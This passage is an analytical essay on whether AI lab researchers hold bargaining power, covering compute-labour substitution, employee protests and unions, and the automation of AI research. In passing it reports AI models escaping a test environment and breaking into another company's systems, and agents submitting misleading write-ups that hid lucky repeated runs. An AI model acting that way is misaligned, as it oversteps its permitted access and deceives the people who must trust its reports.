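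One good reason to distrust the figure of 0.7 is that substitution takes time. A factory that suddenly gets too many workers for its machines can't do much with them next month, but it can reorganise around them over several years. Estimates over longer periods tend to show labour and capital replacing each other more easily. Another good reason is that the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of about two in the manufacturing studies, so they are a poor guide to a hundredfold change. Neither reason shows what the right figure for AI research is.

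Davidson also objects that the studies count workers and ignore how good they are. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to compare a lab where everyone is as good as its median employee with one where everyone is as good as its top employee. Their median guess was that the second lab would progress six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the objection matters for the talent view. Tadepalli makes a similar point about Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Ho's superstars, whose insights a lab can't get by hiring more people, don't fit the model either.

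Davidson argues that a lab with fixed compute isn't limited to a fixed number of experiments. If better methods let it train an equally good model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. A sceptic can reply that the lab will use the better methods to train a more capable model, and that only experiments near the size of that model are informative.

Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. Training runs have also grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Forethought argues that if those experiments were essential, progress in methods should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a strong reply, but labs keep many results secret, so progress may depend on how many near-frontier experiments each leading lab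 can run rather than on the world total. The number per leading lab could have held steady as those labs took a larger share of the chips.

There may also be several ways to make progress, some of which need few large experiments. A lab could improve the software around a model, for example, or use the model's output to create better training data. The ceiling applies only if compute limits all of these ways.

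Finally, Davidson thinks the ceilings implied by the manufacturing figures are too low. After asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant skilled labour, Davidson finds a limit below ten times today's speed implausible and is doubtful about one below 30. That suggests an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement about a situation nobody has seen, and a small change in the elasticity changes the ceiling greatly. An elasticity of 0.83 gives a ceiling of about 30, while 0.91 gives about 1,000, and no existing data could be used to distinguish between the two.

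Even so, Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could well stop an acceleration driven by software alone, though he expects it to matter little at first. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could do the work of 100,000 times as much training compute within a year.

### What past discoveries cost in compute

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers used to find the methods that labs now rely on. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

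Some of the most important innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at top speed could repeat them in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check its quality. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips.

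Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a limit on compute would have blocked. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would have blocked about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. The true number might be lower, because researchers under such a limit would have tried to use less compute. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

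That conclusion is too confident, because the estimates cover only the successful experiments that researchers published. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work each innovation built on, later full-scale tests, secret methods at closed labs, and everything in post-training. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute beyond its final training runs. Even allowing for the share that went to synthetic data and unreleased models, it would hardly have spent that much if a few chips were enough to find and check new methods.

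Counting innovations also treats them all as equally useful. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a cap that blocked half the innovations could block much more than half the benefit. The transformer fits both accounts, since eight chips were enough to invent it, but showing how well it worked at scale took much larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, which also suggests that small experiments miss part of the gain.

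Discovery is also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of compute fell. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s, and accepts that capping compute at that level might slow progress.

Together these findings suggest that no single elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute applies to all AI research. Clever people can achieve a lot with few chips when they are speeding up an existing calculation, because a few short tests are enough to check the result. But testing a new network design may require training a large model, and adding researchers can't replace that run.

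### Who gains power from a shortage

When researchers and experiments are strong complements, whoever controls the scarcer input has power over whoever supplies the other. If a lab has half the compute its researchers could use and the elasticity is 0.1, the same formula implies that doubling its compute would raise research output by 85 percent, while doubling its staff would add almost nothing. A chip supplier could charge that lab a very high price, and the lab would lose little if an ordinary researcher left. If the lab instead had plenty of chips and too few people, its researchers could demand more from it.

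At an elasticity of 2.58, doubling the same lab's compute would add 36 percent and doubling its staff would add 57 percent. The lab could hire more people instead of accepting a chip supplier's price, or buy more chips instead of hiring, so both suppliers and researchers would have less leverage over it.

A big enough walkout or chip embargo would still do serious harm, even if the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right. If a lab starts with the two inputs in balance and then loses half its researchers, its output falls by 46 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and by 27 percent at 2.58. If it loses nine-tenths of them, output falls by 89 percent and 54 percent respectively. The figures are the same for a cut in compute.

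In 2026 the labs were paying a premium for short-term compute and around $1 million a year for an ordinary researcher. If researchers and compute are strong complements, a lab with far too many researchers for its chips would have little reason to pay that much for another. The labs are therefore probably keeping the two roughly in balance, which would leave the labs vulnerable to a large loss of either.

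A shortage of chips also affects some researchers differently from others. Someone who learns how to get the same information from experiments half the size gives the lab as many extra experiments as doubling its chips would. In the lab that was short of compute, those extra experiments raised output by 85 percent. If researchers and compute are strong complements, researchers who only add to the ideas waiting to be tested would therefore have less leverage, while the few who can make experiments need less compute would have much more.

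Withholding chips or researchers from a lab probably gives less leverage over time. A lab that lost its chip supply or a key team would suffer most in the first months, before it found other ways to work. About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible with eight H100s, so a lab that couldn't buy more chips would still have plenty to try. But it might have to leave the improvements that matter most at the frontier to rivals with more compute.

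## Whether employees can change what their companies do

High pay shows that labs struggle to replace their researchers, but not that researchers can decide what a lab builds or whom it sells to. A researcher who bargains alone usually asks for money, chips or a better job, and a company can grant all of those without changing its plans. Changing those plans requires many people who want the same thing and are willing to stop work or leave if they don't get it.

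### Speaking up and leaving

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and attributed their successes to a shared culture and strong bargaining power. Researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and broadly agreed that they were responsible for how people used their work, which made it easy to organise. For example, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed a 2015 open letter on weapons that choose their own targets.

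Bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side if it refuses your demands, and to withstand the dispute yourself. Suppose staff object to a contract worth $20 million a year, and a walkout would delay the company's next model at a cost of $500 million. If the company believes the threat, it should drop the contract. Staff can use this power by speaking up, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", or by leaving, which he called "exit". Speaking up works better when managers think people might leave.

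Belfield thought most conditions favoured AI staff. Their products needed constant upkeep, their employers sold to the public and so could be embarrassed by bad publicity, and replacements were hard to find. They also seemed willing to quit. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. But few AI staff belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements not to discuss their work. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote in a 2024 letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves, according to The Hill.

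Belfield thought the biggest uncertainty was whether universities would train enough new people to weaken employees' position. Demand grew faster than supply, and pay rose sharply. If scarcity were the main source of employees' influence, they should have won more since 2020 than before. They seem to have won less, at least on military work. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) also finds signs that resistance to such work has weakened.

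### DeepMind's ethics board and Project Maven

DeepMind's founders tried to secure control by contract. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to one, and also promised that no military would use DeepMind's technology. The board met once, in 2015. According to Lovely's May 2026 essay, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but stayed after Google responded by raising pay and share awards for them and their staff.

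Google owned the company, its past work and the chips it ran on, so the founders' main alternative was to resign and start again. The pay rise also made it harder for staff to act together, because each person could accept more money separately but they could only win independence as a group.

Google's staff had more success in 2018. In March they learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 of them signed a letter in April opposing it, and some resigned. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract.

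The signatories were only about 3.5 percent of the 85,000 people then working for Google's parent company, and most of them could presumably have been replaced. But Maven was a small contract by Google's standards, so the company could meet their demand without losing much, and it had a public reputation to protect.

Project Maven continued. Palantir, which makes data software for armies and intelligence agencies, took over the work, and Lovely notes that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's models in classified settings through Maven. Belfield describes the dispute as one between staff, managers and the government, any of whom could block a change by refusing to agree. This fits what happened inside Google, but the government needed only one willing supplier, so Google's staff could block only Google's part in the project.

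Staff also had to fight each decision separately. In August 2018, two months after the Maven announcement, Google employees were circulating another letter, this time against a secret plan for a censored search engine in China. Two organisers called the process "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated its board. On Friday the 17th, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They ran a non-profit that controlled the business, so investors couldn't vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back, but on Sunday night the board appointed someone else.

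Microsoft then made the staff's position much stronger. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, with the resources they needed. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated both and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there was a job for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Mira Murati, the board's first choice to stand in for Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him and now said he regretted it.

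Stokel-Walker reports that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. People involved still disagree about exactly what happened.

Researchers who leave a lab usually lose its chips, its software and most of their colleagues. Microsoft could replace all three for OpenAI's staff. It already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to use much of its technology, so if the staff had left together, they could have continued similar work at Microsoft and lost little. The board would have lost nearly everything it controlled.

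Employees' shares also gave them a reason to threaten to quit, though shares normally discourage this. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal endangered the sale, and the best way to save it was to get him back. Employees who cared only about money therefore had as much reason to sign the letter as those who admired him.

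### What OpenAI's staff could have won alone

Without Microsoft's offer, the letter would still have alarmed the directors, but they could have waited to see how many employees left. Many of the 700 would probably have signed anyway, though far fewer would have left. Rival labs were eager to hire OpenAI's researchers, but they would have split up the team, and anyone who left would have risked the value of their shares.

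Investors would also have struggled to sway the board without the staff. They could refuse OpenAI more money, and Microsoft could have made compute harder to get, but these threats work only on a board that wants the company to grow. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Directors who believed that might have accepted a much smaller OpenAI. But they had far less reason to hold out once the staff seemed likely to move to Microsoft and build the same models there, with no non-profit board to restrain them.

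My guess would have to be tentative if I made one, but the facts favour a modest answer:

 staff acting alone could probably have forced the board to explain itself, accept an outside review and add new directors. A complete reversal within four days is much harder to imagine without Microsoft.

The crisis is also weak evidence that staff can steer a lab, because OpenAI's staff wanted the same outcome as its investors. If the 700 had instead demanded that OpenAI delay its next model by a year for safety testing, investors would have sided with the board against them. Microsoft would have had no reason to offer them the jobs it offered in November 2023, and the delay would have threatened the share sale.

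### Military contracts since 2024

Google responded very differently to protest in 2024 than in 2018. Employees wanted it to drop a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google fired about 50 of the protesters and kept the contract. In early 2025 it removed the part of its AI principles that ruled out applications "likely to cause harm", so one of the main gains from the Maven campaign had lasted less than seven years.

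In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded broad permission to use Anthropic's models, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Staff at Google and OpenAI then signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories withheld their names, which is understandable after the dismissals of 2024. Signatures later reached nearly 1,000 at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI.

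The signatories had learned from Maven that one company's refusal achieves little if another agrees. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But within hours of the Pentagon labeling Anthropic a risk, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left the military a lot of discretion.

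More than 600 Google employees signed another letter, asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google still signed an agreement allowing "any lawful use", as did OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and a start-up called Reflection. With seven willing suppliers, staff at any one of them could do little to stop the work. Even if each company had a 50 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of all seven refusing would be less than 1 percent.

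Nearly 1,000 people is also only about half a percent of Google's current workforce, a much smaller share than in 2018. Google now had more to lose by refusing, since the government had just punished Anthropic. Anthropic could hold out because its chief executive wanted to and its founders control the shareholder vote. Its employees may well have supported the decision, but they didn't have to force it.

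### The DeepMind union

In May 2026, staff at DeepMind's British offices voted to unionise, seeking more lasting influence than a letter could give them. Lovely describes the vote as a first for a frontier AI company. The staff wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. DeepMind's founders thought they had won something close to the ethics body in 2014.

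The organisers were considering "research strikes" if Google refused. Strikers would keep making minor updates but avoid work likely to significantly improve Gemini or other core products, and they would try not to be noticed. This would be hard to punish because most research ideas fail anyway, so a manager can't easily tell a striker from a researcher whose ideas haven't worked. But a company that doesn't notice a strike has no reason to make concessions. The organisers would have to announce it, and managers would then start looking for the people involved.

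The strike would probably also have a limited effect. A union would cover about 1,200 people in London, or 12 percent of the roughly 10,200 whom LinkedIn listed at DeepMind in July 2026. If a lab with its staff and compute in balance lost 12 percent of its researchers, the formula for research output implies that its output would fall by about 6 to 8 percent, whether researchers and chips are complements or substitutes. The loss would be larger if the London staff included many of the hardest people to replace, and smaller if only some of the London staff took part.

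The May vote didn't oblige Google to recognise a union. Talks about voluntary recognition went badly, and on November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Google would legally have to respect the result. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports a union official's complaint that managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

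The ballot had not taken place by the start of December. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the union needs more yes votes than no votes, and organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will take part. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November, after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. Recognition would give DeepMind's staff a permanent way to bargain, which Belfield thought AI workers lacked, but it would not by itself make Google give up a military contract.

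### A petition that employers signed

"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, attracted far more senior support than any of the military letters. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

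A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 the number had risen to 1,324, according to Willison. According to one count quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 percent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at DeepMind. Those shares probably understate support among the people who matter most to a lab, since the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta both signed.

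Dario Amodei signed too, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees were therefore not forcing anything on their employers, and nobody threatened to strike or resign. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they asked Washington to act and that no company had to slow down.

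The mild wording made it easier for people with very different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that survival depended on a coordinated slowdown. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and saw the petition as a way to prepare. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. A stronger demand, such as a pause in training that year, would have lost many of these signatories and, almost certainly, their employers' support.

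The petition did achieve something, though, because it addressed the problem that had defeated the earlier letters. A lab that slows down alone can expect its rivals to overtake it, but a government can in principle hold all labs to the same rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for labs to improve their models more slowly. The petition may have made that easier to say in public. But Amodei had signed the petition himself, so it is hard to argue that his staff pushed him into this position.

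### Resigning and recruiting

People who can't change a company from inside can leave and explain why, as several did in 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described departures from several AI companies in February, some in protest. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Fortune (2026) relayed an insider's explanation that the companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Such warnings attract attention, but each resignation removes someone who cared about the problem, and the company can replace them with someone who worries less.

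Refusing to join a company in the first place may put more pressure on it. For years, Amodei has asked candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its policies to say so to the companies they turned down. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said at a conference in 2024, as quoted by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026) claims that rivals become much more interested in a policy "almost without fail" once a few candidates have mentioned it.

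Amodei names no policy that a rival adopted for this reason, and he has an obvious interest in telling candidates that Anthropic is the responsible choice. Still, the mechanism is plausible for policies that cost little. Suppose a rival loses five exceptional researchers, each worth $35 million a year more to it than the next-best candidate. It should be willing to spend up to $175 million a year on whatever would have attracted them. That would pay for a good safety team or more outside testing, but it wouldn't make up for a year's delay to a model that brings in billions.

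Money also makes it harder to know why people join a company. The average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the November share offering, and Fore cites an estimate that 598 employees other than the founders held more than $100 million each. A recruit who hopes for similar gains at another company has little reason to say so when turning down a rival's offer.

### Shares, divided views and models already built

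Wealth on that scale both weakens and strengthens employees' leverage. People who leave early lose their unvested shares, the ones they haven't yet earned. If a quarter of a $40 million stake were unvested, resigning would cost $10 million. Someone who already owns $40 million outright can easily afford to quit. But even that person has a reason to keep quiet, because a campaign that succeeded in slowing the company would probably lower the share price. If the price fell by a quarter, they would also lose $10 million.

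Staff have therefore done best when they asked for something that would cost the company little money, as over Maven, or something investors also wanted, as at OpenAI. Wide agreement helps but isn't necessary, since about 3.5 percent of Google's employees were enough to end its part in Maven. It also isn't sufficient, because the 91 percent of OpenAI's employees who signed the letter threatening to quit needed another employer to go to.

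Employees' influence may soon face a harder test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some staff feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

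These employees are closer to the work than the people who signed the military letters, and many of them would be very hard to replace. But they disagree about what to ask for. Those who think the problem is fixable want time and resources to fix it, and might see a strike as a waste of both. Those who want training to stop would be asking their employer to give up its place at the frontier while its rivals kept training.

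Employees' leverage also depends on when they use it. A lab needs its best researchers to design and train a new model, and it can't stockpile their future ideas. Researchers who refuse to work on the next model can delay it, but if they wait until a dangerous one is finished, the company can release it and keep it running with a much smaller group.

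## Whether automated AI research will end researchers' leverage

If AI systems could design and train the next model, a lab could carry on without the researchers who left.

### How research labour could turn into compute

A lab that wants another human researcher has to find one, outbid its rivals and wait for the person to start. If its AI systems could do research, it could run another copy as soon as it had spare chips, so its supply of researchers would depend on its supply of compute.

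This would also limit pay. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and an AI system can do exactly the same work with $150,000 of compute. The lab would have no reason to pay the researcher more than $150,000, even if few people had the same skills. A walkout would delay the lab's work only until it got more chips. The money that now goes to researchers would go to cloud companies and chipmakers, and the labs with the most to spend would get the most research done.

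Lovely makes this argument directly to AI researchers: "Should you succeed, your leverage goes away first, then ours." Some people predicted that AI research would be fully automated during 2026. Lovely expected it to take longer but urged researchers to use their power while they had it. Some people concerned about AI safety thought safety researchers in particular might have only 12 to 18 months left from early 2026, because AI was quickly learning to do their junior colleagues' work.

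Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar future as one of three scenarios. In that scenario, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace of progress depends entirely on the availability of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods.

The worry already affects how some researchers plan their careers. A financial adviser to newly rich tech workers told Axios that even clients with a lot of stock often ask what they would do if their high earnings stopped.

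### Why good judgement could become more valuable

Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects the best researchers to earn even more. Ho argues that as research becomes managing "an army of Claudes", people with deep intuition and years of experience running research will become more productive, and $100 million a year might not be enough to hire them.

Suppose one researcher's choices of what to try make a team 10 percent more productive than a colleague's choices would. If the team does the work of three people, the better choices add the equivalent of 0.3 people. If the team consists of AI agents doing the work of 300 people, the better choices add the equivalent of 30 people, so the same judgement is worth 100 times as much.

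Ho's prediction depends on people remaining better than AI at choosing what to try. It also applies mainly to top researchers. A junior researcher who mostly carries out other people's ideas is competing with the agents. If there were fewer junior jobs, fewer people would presumably gain the experience that Ho expects labs to pay for.

### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would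 have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents run. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. At customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. At those prices, the heaviest users' AI labour costs more than the roughly $1 million a year an ordinary frontier-lab researcher earns, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

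This looks more like the army of agents Ho describes than Lovely's scenario of AI replacing staff. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI runs. It sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into 378 detailed categories and rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the work fully autonomously. The categories are weighted by staff time, as Tadepalli notes, which makes the 26 percent more informative than a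 share of code. But Claude also did the rating, so the figure warrants some caution.

Faster work on individual tasks may not speed up a lab's overall progress by as much. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became a new bottleneck. It estimated that overall progress would double only if staff productivity gains were roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast.

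METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since produced the best outside estimate. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That is closer to Redwood's view than to Anthropic's, although AI was probably helping staff more by October than in the spring.

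The estimate is hard to check. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best.

### Tests of whole research projects

If researchers' remaining advantage is judgement, the most useful tests make AI choose its own approach. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the submissions scored the agents' results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

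MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish, were bad at abandoning failed approaches, lost track of their resources, drifted from their instructions and responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design. Most of these are failures of judgement. Two projects are a very small sample, though a repeat with a different model failed in the same ways.

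Epoch AI's October test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), was closer to work at a frontier lab. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a post-training method that beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

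On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15 percent. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), found that Fable 5 reached 2 percent, which is practically no improvement.

Both models' write-ups were misleading. The agents had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by luck, and Sol's write-up didn't mention this. A lab that can't trust such reports needs people to check them, so experienced researchers still have work even when the agents run the experiments.

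The test covered only one invention, and more compute might have helped. A cluster of 20,000 chips could supply 3,000 chip-hours in nine minutes. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better but still didn't match the SDPO paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

Anthropic's test of judgement had more mixed results. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. AI may therefore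 be better at preventing researchers' mistakes than at replacing their best ideas.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

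In late 2026, public models could do most of the engineering but could not complete a whole research project to a professional standard. The labs also have stronger private models, so these tests may understate what AI can already do inside the labs.

### What the remaining human tasks are worth

Tadepalli's October 2026 economic model helps show what happens to researchers as AI takes over more of their tasks. It divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

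The tasks are complements. If AI writes code instantly but only people can decide what to build, the lab still has to wait for the decisions. However much AI labour it has, its research output can't exceed

number of researchers ÷ (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the exponent is about 2.6. If half of the tasks need people, output can't exceed about six times what the researchers would produce alone. If a tenth do, the limit is about 370 times.

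The same model gives the value of a researcher at each stage. Suppose output and the value of an extra researcher both equal 1 when a lab has no AI, and the lab then gets 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research output | Value of an extra researcher | Output lost if half the researchers leave | Output gained by doubling AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
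| 50% | 5.8 | 5.7 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 207 | 143 | 40% | 20% |
| 99% | 959 | 41 | 4% | 93% |
| 100% | 1,001 | 1 | 0.05% | 100% |

Automation first makes researchers much more valuable and then almost irrelevant, so Ho and Lovely could both be right, but about different periods. When AI can do half of the tasks, a lab gains almost nothing from more chips and badly needs people for the other half. When AI can do 90 percent, each researcher is worth far more because so much AI work depends on the remaining tasks. At 99 percent, more chips would nearly double output, while losing half the researchers would reduce it by only 4 percent.

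Even then, researchers would have some power if they all acted together, and much more than any one of them would have alone. Every task is necessary, so the lab's research would stop if nobody remained to do the last 1 percent. But the lab would need to keep only a few people to avoid that, and it could afford to pay them enormous sums, which would make a union of all the researchers hard to hold together.

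With only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, an extra researcher's value peaks sooner. It is 3.5 when AI can do half of the tasks, 1.2 at 90 percent and 1 at 99 percent. At 99 percent, there are more researchers than the human-only tasks need, so some have to do work that AI could also do. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-days to each human day is closer to this case, although an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's. So researchers gain most if AI labour becomes very abundant before AI can do most of their tasks.

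### How quickly the human share could shrink

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes a mix of short and long research tasks in which each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work that only humans can do. At that rate, the human-only share of research work would fall from 50 percent to 1 percent in about a year and a half. Other plausible assumptions about the mix give roughly one to four years.

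The actual change could take longer, because METR's tasks have clear measures of success, unlike choosing a research direction. An agent that can finish a month-long programming project might still be bad at deciding whether the project was worth the time.

Tadepalli also uses the model to examine whether AI research could accelerate indefinitely without more chips or people. This would require capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed. Capability easily exceeds its own threshold. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both thresholds were met in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that the data are too weak to treat this figure as a probability.

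Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. This suggests that AI may learn to do researchers' tasks before a fixed stock of chips can supply abundant AI labour, which would weaken researchers' bargaining power. AI labour would then be the lab's scarcest input, and the lab could get more of it by buying chips. Compute would matter even more if large experiments are also essential, a possibility Tadepalli's model leaves out.

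### Who has power once AI can do everything

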